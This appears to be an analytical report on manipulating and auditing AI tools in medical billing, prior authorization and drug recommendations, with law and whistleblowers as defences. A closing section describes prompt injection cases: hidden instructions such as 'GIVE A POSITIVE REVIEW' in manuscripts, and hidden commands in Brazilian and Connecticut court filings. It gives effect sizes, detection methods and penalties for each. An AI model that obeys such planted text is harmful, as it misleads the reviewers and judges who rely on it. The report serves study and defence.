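A paired test can't detect a preference that a vendor trained into the model, because the tester can't remove it the way they can remove an advertisement from the conversation. Detecting such a preference requires comparing the model with another product or an earlier version. Differences between products are informative but hard to interpret. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with patients who consulted a chatbot before a medical visit, found that models from different developers varied widely in how cautious they were about medication. The study attributes this to design choices rather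 than medical evidence, but a developer can make such choices without being paid by a sponsor.

### Comparing versions

A hospital can run the same set of cases before and after each update and compare the answers. It should record each run's date, product version, account type and location, and whether the system searched for sources. If the vendor won't reveal the version, Wójcik and colleagues advise noting that instead of leaving the field blank.

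A model can change while its name stays the same. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 percent of trials, although the earlier study's results implied about 71 percent. They think OpenAI probably changed the model's safety training between the two studies, since the name covers several versions. With 100 trials, their figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

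Comparing each new version with the oldest one on record is also worthwhile. If five updates each move a drug's share by three points, a test with 1,000 answers per version will probably miss each step but would easily detect the total change of 15 points.

Some changes will have innocent causes, such as a new guideline or the withdrawal of a competing drug. Clinicians can mark the cases these events affect before the comparison. If the share also rises in the unmarked cases, the hospital should ask the vendor what changed and whether it signed any new sponsors.

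### Diagnoses without matching treatment

Paired tests require access to the tool, but an auditor who has only the bills can look for diagnoses that should also appear on other bills. An acute stroke, for example, normally puts a patient in a hospital. If a doctor's office reports a stroke and no hospital reports it in the same year, the office's diagnosis code is probably wrong.

HHS OIG's *Toolkit* publishes the database queries that OIG auditors use to find such codes in Medicare Advantage data. The queries compare diagnoses with procedures, prescriptions and other records. By November 2023, OIG's audits had found that medical records did not support about 70 percent of the flagged codes, so roughly 30 percent of the flags were false alarms.

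According to a summary of the toolkit by RAAPID, a software vendor, auditors found 90 percent of flagged codes (4,081 of 4,543) unsupported in the eight diagnosis groups that the toolkit documents in detail. The share varied by diagnosis, from 79 percent for embolism (a blocked blood vessel) to 96 percent for acute stroke and breast cancer.

The stroke check did even better in a later audit. HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026) examined 97 patients with this pattern, and none of their medical records supported the stroke code. The auditors estimated $462 million in net overpayments for 2021 and recommended that CMS adopt a procedure to prevent such payments. CMS did not say whether it agreed.

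The check works less well for conditions with several possible treatments. In the maternity anemia study, a rule that flagged every anemia code without a transfusion would flag about six in seven women with that code even at ordinary hospitals, and many of them probably received iron. Counting iron as a treatment would reduce the false alarms, but a hospital could then pass by prescribing iron tablets to everyone. A flag should therefore lead to a chart review before anyone refuses payment, so that insurers don't gain another automated way to deny valid claims.

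### Ranking organizations that game a payment model

An auditor with thousands of organizations to choose from also needs to know where to start. The highest billing rates are a poor guide, because some organizations have sicker patients. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues developed a method for this problem in *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024). It builds on strategic classification, a field of machine learning that studies how people change the information they give a model once they know how the model uses it.

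In strategic classification, an organization reports whatever earns it the most after the cost of exaggerating. The new method gives each organization its own level of reluctance, written λ:

*profit = payout for the reported rate − λ × cost of the gap between the reported and true rates*

An organization with a lower λ exaggerates more. If the payout equals the reported rate and the cost is λ times the square of the gap between the reported and true rates, the best exaggeration is 1/(2λ). The table extends an example from the paper.

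| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 5% | 12% |
| Reluctance to exaggerate (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| Rate the plan reports | 10% | about 14% |
| Rate it would report for Plan A's patients | 10% | about 7% |

Plan B reports more disease, but Plan A exaggerates three times as much. An auditor who went by reported rates would investigate the wrong plan. The auditor also can't calculate λ, which requires knowing how many patients really have the disease. But Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the last row is enough to rank the plans correctly.

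To estimate that row, they train a model to predict whether a patient will receive a diagnosis from the patient's characteristics and plan. They then keep the patient the same, change the plan and see how the prediction changes. Averaging over many patients shows which of two plans would report more disease in the same people, and comparing every pair ranks the plans.

The method assumes that all plans face the same payment formula and similar costs of exaggerating, that they have some comparable patients, and that the data include every relevant difference between those patients. It also assumes that any remaining difference between plans is gaming. This last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a plan whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would appear to be gaming.

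No real dataset lists the true offenders, so the team first tested the causal method on simulated data with 20 organizations and 500 patients each. When the organizations' patients differed a lot, auditing the seven organizations that the method ranked most suspicious caught 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average. A common method that looks for unusual records caught 52 percent, and choosing seven at random would catch 35 percent. Ranking by payouts did worse than chance when the patients differed most. When all the organizations had similar patients, the causal method lost its advantage over the search for unusual records.

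The team then applied it to 37,893 people in traditional Medicare. They used each person's characteristics and diagnoses from 2018 to predict whether they would have a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. Data from private insurers are hard to get, so the team ranked states instead. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. Four of the five statistics most strongly associated with gaming measured how common for-profit providers were.

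This is weak evidence because the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.29, and only one of those five was statistically significant. With 104 statistics, about five should pass that test by chance. States also don't decide how to bill, and doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason than private plans to record every diagnosis. The simulation shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but the Medicare study doesn't show that they hold in practice.

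Chang and colleagues suggest running the ranking alongside existing audits for a while without acting on it. An insurer could use it this way to choose which hospitals' charts to read, and a hospital could use it to compare its own clinics. But the ranking only finds differences, so if every hospital bought the same coding tool and used the same loose threshold, none would stand out.

### Who could run the tests

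The parties with the easiest access to the data also have a stake in the results. Insurers want to find upcoding, hospitals want to find wrongful denials, and vendors want their products to pass. HHS OIG works for the government, which saves money when auditors find overpayments, but its queries are public, so others can check them. Some of Wójcik's team work for LUX MED, a private healthcare company that could gain or lose from rules about where chatbots send patients.

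A university laboratory that takes no money from the companies involved is a better candidate to do the testing. Maier and colleagues work at a German university and published their answers, labels and analysis scripts, so skeptics can repeat the analysis. In healthcare, hospitals, insurers and vendors could all pay into a common fund for testing, but none of them should choose the tester or be able to cut off its fees. Practice Fusion's overseer, by contrast, depended on the company for both payment and documents.

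For a disputed coding or authorization tool, the hospital and the insurer could agree on the cases and the scoring before the test begins. The laboratory should publish its method but keep some cases secret, because a vendor that knew them all could tune its product to pass.

Even an independent laboratory can only establish that a product's answers favour someone's interests. Wójcik and colleagues point out that outside tests cannot identify the cause, which might be the training data, a search ranking or an instruction that a sponsor paid for. Finding the cause would require the vendor's logs, old versions and contracts, which a vendor with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

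## Law, disclosure and whistleblowers as defenses

A hospital can check its own settings, but it relies on prosecutors and regulators to fine a drug maker or search an insurer's files. In the gain test, the law affects the chance of detection and the penalty. Suppose a hospital falsely adds acute respiratory failure to a bill and collects an extra $3,000. The table shows how likely detection must be before this stops being profitable.

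| What the hospital pays if caught | Total per false code | Chance of detection that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| The money back | $3,000 | 100% |
| Twice the money | $6,000 | 50% |
| Triple damages plus the minimum penalty under the False Claims Act | $22,946 | 13% |

Defendants who settle usually avoid the amount in the last row. The Justice Department has long left per-claim penalties out of its settlements, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

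The first row is close to what many states allow when the victim is a private insurer. Leder-Luis and Malani explain that state civil penalties for this kind of fraud are typically limited to a refund and exclusion from the insurer's plan, though a few states allow jail. The patients in the Blue Cross study had commercial insurance, so the federal act would not apply even if someone proved that their anemia codes were false.

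### Paying for a recommendation

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value for recommending or ordering something that a federal health program covers. The Practice Fusion case showed that it applies to software companies as well as doctors. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) treated that case as a sign of what AI would make possible, although Practice Fusion's alert followed fixed rules.

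Prosecutors have to prove why the company paid, but not that the software changed any prescriptions. The variation in a language model's answers is therefore no great obstacle to a criminal charge if the company's emails clearly show an improper motive for the payment.

The varied answers matter more when the government tries to recover its money. A claim "resulting from" a kickback counts as false under the False Claims Act, but federal appeals courts disagree about what that phrase means. Several require proof that the claim would not have existed without the kickback, while at least one accepts a looser link.

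Suppose a sponsor's payment affects an assistant as much as the advertisements did in Omar's experiment, raising the drug's share of answers from 35 to 47.6 percent, and doctors follow the answers. Out of 1,000 patients, 476 get the drug, 126 of them because of the payment, but nobody can tell which 126. The chance that the payment caused any one prescription is 126 ÷ 476, or about 26 percent, which falls short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The government could have excellent statistics on the total damage and still struggle to prove that any particular claim was false. Under the looser test, all 476 claims might count as false.

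### What the hospital knew about its bills

In a billing dispute, the government must show that a claim was false, that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay, and that the defendant knew the claim was false. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard count as knowledge. Since the Supreme Court's *SuperValu* decision in 2023, courts have asked what the defendant actually believed, so a company can't escape liability because its lawyers later find a reasonable-sounding reading of the rule.

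A federal appeals court applied this in 2026 in *Sheldon v. Allergan*, according to Gibson Dunn. A drug maker had written to CMS asking it to change the wording of a pricing rule, and CMS refused. The court's ruling only lets the case continue, on the grounds that the letter and the guidance CMS then issued supported an inference that the company knew its reported prices might be false.

A coding tool has no beliefs, so a court would ask what the people who bought, configured and monitored it believed. If a vendor warned a hospital that lowering a threshold would make the tool suggest anemia for women who don't meet the criteria, and the hospital lowered it anyway, the warning, like CMS's refusal, would be evidence of what the defendant believed.

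Varied outputs also make it harder to show which claims were false. Vohra's one-entry menu allegedly turned every minor procedure into the same false bill. In the earlier example of a lowered threshold, suggestions of acute respiratory failure rose from 20 to 35 per 1,000 charts, but some of the extra 15 may be correct, and a doctor accepted each one that was billed. Prosecutors would need clinicians to find the false codes in the charts, and then logs or emails to show that a manager knew about the increase.

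### Recoveries and whistleblowers

The Justice Department reported $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments for fiscal 2025, up from $2.9 billion the year before. Healthcare accounted for $5.7 billion, and cases started by whistleblowers for $5.3 billion. Gibson Dunn counted more than $1.8 billion for the first half of 2026, including about $550 million from one customs case. A record year is weak evidence that detection has improved, because a single case can change the total this much.

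A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can generally receive 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. If the invented hospital in the ranking example paid its assumed $2 million penalty, an employee who reported the loose threshold could receive $300,000 to $600,000. She might wait years for the money and lose her job in the meantime.

Many whistleblowers are now outsiders who search public government data for signs of fraud. The Justice Department attributes over 45 percent of whistleblower complaints since fiscal 2024 to these data miners. New whistleblower suits rose from about 980 in fiscal 2024 to nearly 1,300 in fiscal 2025, and more than 780 were filed in the first half of fiscal 2026. In April 2026, the department invited data miners to explain their methods to its fraud lawyers.

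Data miners can find a hospital that bills for a diagnosis three times as often as its neighbors, but the public data don't contain the threshold a manager chose or the contract a vendor signed with a drug maker. The growth in filings therefore probably does more to expose unusual billing than schemes like Practice Fusion's.

Cases centered on an AI tool are still rare. Gibson Dunn summarizes the main resolutions of $2 million or more from the first half of 2026 and describes none of them as centered on one. The clearest federal example is the 2025 case over Troy Health's automated enrollments. Texas's attorney general also settled with a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

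Ordinary automation has already led to liability, though. In February 2026 a gastroenterology practice paid $4.75 million over allegations that included automatically ordering special stains on tissue samples without a pathologist first deciding that the samples needed them. An AI agent that orders tests by default could raise the same issue.

### How well enforcement deters

The best evidence that lawsuits deter fraud is that deterrence saved ten times as much as the settlements recovered in the case of heart defibrillators. Leder-Luis found a similarly large effect on hospitals that inflated their bills to collect Medicare's extra payments for unusually costly patients. Both schemes left a clear trace in the billing data. The ten-to-one ratio is probably too optimistic for AI steering, because a small change in a model's ranking leaves a fainter trace.

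Fines may also miss the people who benefited. Leder-Luis and Malani cite research by Gupta and colleagues, who found that for-profit hospitals used their windfalls from the costly-patient scheme to enrich executives and shareholders.

Payment audits don't require proof of intent. Shi studied the private contractors that Medicare hires to look for unnecessary hospital admissions. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped billing for rather than from refunds. But audits only deter coding that an auditor would reject. Using Medicare audit data, Joiner and colleagues found signs of upcoding in 0.5 percent of hospitalizations and 2.5 percent of physician services. The rise in complex stays in the Blue Cross study was much larger, even at ordinary hospitals. The two studies cover different patients and years, but the gap suggests that much of the growth in coding is either accurate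 or too defensible for an auditor to reject.

Leder-Luis and other economists have also compared prior authorization with prosecution. Medicare was paying for many needless ambulance rides to dialysis clinics, and it began requiring prior approval in some states before others. The requirement cut spending much more than criminal and civil cases did.

Prior authorization works well against providers because it stops the payment without anyone having to prove what the provider knew. But in the ranking example, the insurer's approval threshold was the threat with the highest expected harm to patients. In the ambulance case, Medicare was protecting public money, whereas a private insurer that uses the same tool keeps the savings.

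### The disclosure rule and its removal

A doctor looking at an alert usually can't tell who paid for it. Since January 2025, federally certified medical records software has had to show its users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The definition of a predictive tool also covers language models, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024).

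An older, much shorter requirement covered a citation for the advice, details of the developer, the funding source and the date of release or revision, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), slides from the federal office that runs the certification program.

A vendor can lie about its funding even when disclosure is required, but hiding a sponsor then means making a false written statement that prosecutors can use as evidence of intent.

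In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the disclosures for predictive tools, and it finalized the change on October 26, 2026. The 31 disclosures end on December 28, 2026, along with the developer's duty to manage the tools' risks. The final rule was milder in other ways. ONC dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the rule as significantly scaled back.

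Sources conflict on whether software must still name the funder of a simple alert like Practice Fusion's. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, describes removing only the AI "model card" requirements, which suggests that the older duty to name the funder survives. But Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the provisions on displaying such information among the deletions, which suggests that this duty was removed too.

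ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the information, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened it. It also said the expected benefits had not appeared, other technology companies in healthcare faced no such rule, and removing the rule would help innovation.

California's attorney general replied with findings from an inquiry his office began in 2022. Many hospitals told his staff that they relied on vendors' assurances and knew little about how the models worked. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. The respondents belong to a group that promotes responsible AI, so they may care more about transparency than most hospitals do.

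The two sides are partly talking about different readers. ONC is probably right that a doctor on a night shift won't read 31 facts about a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic points out that the committee buying the software might read them, and that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but a small clinic has less power to insist than a large hospital chain.

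### State laws on denial by algorithm

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision. An insurer may still use AI in its reviews, but the tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about a group. The state's two insurance regulators enforce the law and may inspect the tools, and a health plan that willfully violates it commits a crime.

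Other states have followed. An Arizona law that took effect on July 1, 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and "exercise independent medical judgment". The director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. King & Spalding's *Aetna’s New ‘Level of Severity Inpatient Payment Policy’ and the Two-midnight Rule* concludes that directors may apparently still use AI, but that it is unclear how far they can rely on it.

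As worded, Arizona's law requires more than a signature, so reviews as fast as Cigna's reportedly were would probably violate it. To enforce the law, a regulator would need the insurer's internal review records, because the denial letter looks the same whether the review was thorough or cursory.

These laws also don't cover the largest disputes, because state insurance rules generally don't govern coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage or in plans where an employer pays the claims itself. For example, the lawsuit over nH Predict concerns Medicare Advantage members, so California's ban on relying solely on group data likely doesn't apply, even though the tool compares each patient with millions of others.

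The laws also don't clearly cover EviCore's "dial", because the software only approves requests and people make the denials. A California regulator might argue that raising the approval threshold "delays" care by sending more patients to human review, but an insurer would answer that the law requires human review.

### Steering outside these laws

The kickback law doesn't stop a drug maker from paying a fair price for a labeled advertisement next to a chatbot's answer. It also doesn't cover truthful but one-sided articles that a chatbot might draw on, since no one has submitted a false claim or paid for a recommendation.

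Aggressive but accurate coding is lawful too, but an insurer can face legal claims if it doesn't withdraw diagnoses it finds to be unsupported. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over allegations about its Medicare Advantage diagnoses. The government said Aetna used chart reviews to find additional diagnoses to submit, but failed to withdraw existing ones that the same reviews showed were unsupported.

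The case gives anyone designing a coding tool a perverse incentive not to check for unsupported codes. An organization that finds such codes and keeps them has a legal problem, but one whose software never checks for them may not, unless prosecutors can show that it avoided checking on purpose. The one-sided tool described earlier is therefore profitable and, for now, carries fairly little legal risk.

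A private insurer's threshold for approving care escapes anti-fraud law for a different reason. The law mainly protects whoever pays the bill. Leder-Luis and Malani note that prosecutors rarely act when a provider delivers and bills for less care than the patient qualifies for, because the insurer loses nothing. A patient whose insurer sets its threshold too high is in much the same position. She can appeal or sue over the insurer's contract, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs have done, but she can't accuse the insurer of billing the government for care it refused.

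### Whether heavier rules would help

These gaps are a reason for stricter law, but stricter law has costs. ONC estimates that its final rule will save $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value. Practice Fusion forecast that the Purdue alert would add $8.5 million to $11.3 million in drug sales. If the disclosures accounted for all of the rule's savings, they would have to prevent roughly 10 to 13 such alerts a year to pay for themselves in drug spending alone. This comparison is biased against disclosure, because the savings come from the whole rule and an opioid alert can cause deaths as well as extra spending. But it shows why 31 required facts are harder to defend than a single line naming the funder.

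Regulators also worry that rules discourage investment, and the software vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of ONC's changes. There is little evidence that the disclosures slowed adoption. Almost all large health systems adopted AI documentation tools while the rule was in force, though it may not have applied to many of those tools.

Over-deterrence is the more serious objection. If upcoding affects 0.5 percent of hospital stays, or 500 in every 100,000, a screen that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would produce 450 correct flags and 4,975 false ones. If the government punished hospitals on flags like these, an honest hospital might stop recording real diagnoses that look suspicious. Requiring proof of knowledge protects honest hospitals, which is a good reason to keep the requirement even though it makes AI cases harder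 to win.

Doubling the fine reduces a dishonest hospital's expected profit as much as doubling the chance of detection. With a 5 percent chance of detection and a $6,000 penalty, either change takes another $300 off the expected profit from each false code. But a higher fine also raises what an honest hospital loses when an auditor is wrong, while better detection can reduce those mistakes. A duty to keep old model versions, records of threshold changes and sponsorship contracts would help investigators clear honest hospitals as well as catch dishonest ones.

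## Trying the method on peer review, law and finance

This method was built on American medical billing and might work only there. Academic manuscripts, court filings and company reports offer a partial check, because in each case someone who wants a favorable decision writes a document that an AI system may read. The questions are the same as in medicine: who gains, which of the five places they can reach, what they lose if caught, and whether they have an easier way to get the same result.

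### Manuscripts that instruct their reviewers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to recommend whether to publish a paper. Some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot instead of reading it. An author who expects this can hide an instruction in white or microscopic text, which a person won't see but the chatbot will read.

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported such instructions in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. Most of the papers were in computer science, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

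Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts on arXiv by searching for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW". Ten contained only an instruction to give a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, including the trivial weaknesses it should mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites. The true number is probably higher, since an author can hide text in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper.

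One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit its author. An author could have told the model to review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the score. But Lin doesn't assume that every author meant to cheat, because the near-identical wording suggests that some simply copied it from each other.

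Conference organizers then set traps of the kind Lin describes. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in every paper submitted for 2026, directing any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, and Agarwal and colleagues write that the method strongly limits false accusations. The organizers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked each match. They found 795 reviews that broke this agreement, written by 506 people, and rejected 497 papers those people had submitted.

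NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. The reviewer Sören Auer noticed the text and at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted it, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). A dishonest author could now blame the conference for hidden text, although that would be hard to do if the text ordered praise for the paper.

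### How far hidden text moves a score

The size of the effect varied between experiments. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an instruction to be positive raised the average AI rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which the average rose from 5.34 to 7.99. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) looked at papers that a model had first scored below 8. The injected text raised GPT-4o-mini's score for 96 percent of these papers from one conference and 26 percent from another.

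Part of the explanation may be that AI reviewers are already generous. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, generated 1,000 reviews of papers from a 2024 conference. Simple hidden text pushed acceptance as high as 100 percent, but many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95 percent of the time anyway. An author gains almost nothing by manipulating a model like that. The reviewer's instructions also matter, since the hidden text had no effect when Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments.

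Suppose one reviewer in ten pastes the paper into a model and each paper has four reviewers. An author then has about a 34 percent chance of getting at least one review from a model. A single affected review would raise the paper's average score by 0.09 points on the lower estimate (0.35 ÷ 4) and 0.66 on the higher one. An increase of 0.09 would rarely change a decision, but 0.66 could get a borderline paper accepted.

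The text takes a minute to add, though, and in 2025 few journals stated a penalty for it. Under the gain test, even a small chance of success could make adding it worthwhile for an author who expected nobody to look for it.

### Hidden commands in court

Lawyers have the same access as academics because they write the documents that a court or an opponent may feed to an AI system. A year before the first American sanction, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that hidden text could bias a court's AI summaries. Lawyers who tried it informally found that some models flagged the text and others didn't, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

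Many real attempts have now been made, most of them in Brazil, where courts use AI widely. The first three cases in the table come from Tavares (2026), *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, a BBC News Brasil report. The Supreme Court case comes from Macia (2026), *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*. The Connecticut case comes from Bush and Gray (2026), *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, an article by two lawyers.

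| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Who found it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor court in Parauapebas, Brazil | A superficial reply to the claim | The court | Fine of 84,200 reais |
| São Paulo state court | Free legal aid and an urgent order | The court, with its own AI tools | Judge demanded an explanation |
| Court in Ibirité, Brazil | Summaries that favor the plaintiff | The opposing bank's lawyers | Fine of 8,100 reais |
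| Brazil's Supreme Court | A favorable view of the appeal | The court's technology office | Two justices voted for a fine of 3,242 reais |
| Connecticut Superior Court | Agreement with the plaintiff | A judge reading on paper | Loss of electronic filing |

*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by November 2026. The count shows that people try this, but doesn't show that it works. The Connecticut judge doesn't use AI to review filings, and Cristiano Zanin, the Supreme Court justice handling the appeal, said he doesn't use it for his analysis. Brazilian rules also require a person to review AI output in every case.

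In Parauapebas, the text told an AI system to contest the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so this reads like an attempt to sabotage the employer's software, although Bush and Gray describe the court's system as the target. It had little chance to work, because the employer never filed a defense. The plaintiff won part of the claim by default, according to an article from OAB-MT, a Brazilian state bar association.

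The fine in that case was 10 percent of the 842,500 reais claimed. Suppose the lawyers would have earned 30 percent of a full award, or about 253,000 reais. If they had a 5 percent chance of being caught, the hidden text needed to raise their chance of winning by only about 1.7 percentage points to cover the expected fine. If they had a 50 percent chance of being caught, it needed to raise their chance of winning by about 17 points.

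Detection is becoming more likely, because anyone can find white text by pasting a document into a plain text editor or comparing it with the printed page. Filings also stay on record, so hidden text can be found later. The São Paulo petition dated from 2025, and the court found the text in 2026. Lawyers risk suspension as well as a fine. The bar in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer during its investigation, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026), and a suspended lawyer loses income from every client.

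Bush and Gray warn that AI used for contract review and evidence search could be manipulated. A company could hide text in a contract or in documents it hands over during a lawsuit, and the other side's AI summary might then omit a damaging clause or email. The company's motive and access are clear, but these examples are hypothetical.

### Company reports written for software

Companies listed on American stock markets must publish regular financial reports, and investors often have software read them first. Executives gain if the software's assessment raises the share price. They control the wording of the reports, so they can try to influence the assessment without interfering with anyone's system.

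*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether companies write differently when software reads their filings. It measured machine readership mainly by how often automated programs downloaded a company's filings. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily and that contained fewer words it was likely to score as negative. The change in tone followed the 2011 publication of a list of negative words designed for financial reports, which supports the explanation that companies were adapting their writing to software.

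Making a report easier to process can help everyone. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper on AI in financial research, cites evidence that companies disclosed more detail after a rule made their reports easier to analyze. The change in tone is closer to steering, because a company that replaces a listed word with an unlisted synonym gets a better score without improving its business.

The trick of swapping one word for another may be losing its value. A swap automatically changes a word count, but a language model would probably recognize a loss under a different name. *Reading Is Not Using* separates finding a disclosure from using it, and examines whether a statement that a model retrieves perfectly also affects its judgment. A company could therefore write a sentence that every system finds without changing any rating.

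Securities law punishes materially false statements, but it doesn't require a company to choose the most negative accurate word. The expected penalty for choosing a more favorable one is therefore close to zero, and the company pays only for some of an editor's time. As with a drug maker's truthful but one-sided articles, the cheapest form of manipulation is legal and hard to distinguish from good writing.

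### What carries over from medicine

| Field | Who gains | Place they can reach | Penalty | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Authors | The input for one case | Withdrawal and a damaged reputation | Visible, emphatic claims of novelty |
| Courts | Lawyers and litigants | The input for one case | Fines, suspension, loss of electronic filing | A clear visible summary of the arguments |
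| Company reports | Executives and shareholders | The input, and the retrieval sources of investors' tools | Little, if the words are accurate | Accurate words that software scores well |

In all three fields, the people who tried to influence the AI system were ordinary users with a legitimate reason to submit documents. They used text and didn't need to alter a model or break into anything. This matches the medical evidence on billing notes and authorization requests.

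The method was worse at predicting how people would manipulate the AI. Hidden instructions failed the substitution test in the hospital example, but authors and lawyers used them anyway. In the Supreme Court appeal, the hidden passages contained more than 400 words of favorable argument that the lawyer could have included as visible text.

One reason is that a hidden command can add to a persuasive document instead of replacing it. A hospital that has already lowered its coding threshold gains little by planting text that triggers the same suggestions, but a lawyer who has written the best brief he can may still hope that a hidden command will help. The substitution test should therefore compare the lawful route with the attack alone and with the two combined.

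Some people also had little to lose or didn't weigh the risk. Matthew Elliott, the Connecticut plaintiff, represented himself and had no law license at stake. He hid more text after the judge ordered him to explain the first batch (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). The record is also skewed, because hidden text leaves proof and lawful one-sided writing doesn't, so we can't tell how many authors and lawyers chose the latter.

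Manipulators in medicine can plausibly deny intent, but this is only partly true in peer review, law and finance. A company can defend its choice of words much as a hospital can defend a coding threshold. But a Brazilian judicial note, CIJMG (2026), calls hidden commands inherently intentional. People caught using them still offered excuses. Elliott said he was auditing the court's AI, and the Parauapebas lawyers said they were protecting their client from it. The Connecticut judge didn't believe Elliott and treated the concealment as evidence of his purpose.

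Other parts of the medical threat model depend on how American healthcare is paid for. An insurer keeps the money when it rejects a claim, but a court doesn't, and a conference earns nothing extra by rejecting a good paper. This removes the main reason to suspect the system's owner, although that reason would return if a private company used AI to settle complaints against itself. Extra payment for each added diagnosis and kickback laws tied to federal health programs are also specific to healthcare. A lawyer or author usually gains from one decision at a time, whereas a setting in a hospital's AI system affects thousands of decisions.

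Litigation also has a safeguard that medical billing mostly lacks, because the opposing side has a strong reason to search filings for tricks. The bank's lawyers in Ibirité found one in the plaintiff's appeal. By contrast, Medicare generally pays a claim without reading the chart. A prior authorization request is the medical document most like a court filing, since both argue for a decision. The hospital ranking used a 1 percent annual chance of hidden instructions, based on a laboratory's test reports, but the court cases suggest a higher figure for authorization requests.

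These comparisons are a weak test of the method, because the incidents in all three fields were already public. A fairer test would be to name the suspects before anyone catches them, and patent offices are a good place to try it. American patent examiners already use an AI tool to search for similar inventions, and Bush and Gray point out that a competitor can lawfully submit documents to the file of someone else's application. That gives the competitor access, and it has a motive because it gains if the patent ends up narrower. A hidden command probably wouldn't work on the search tool, but hidden technical terms might change which documents it finds. Bush and Gray describe no case of anyone trying this.
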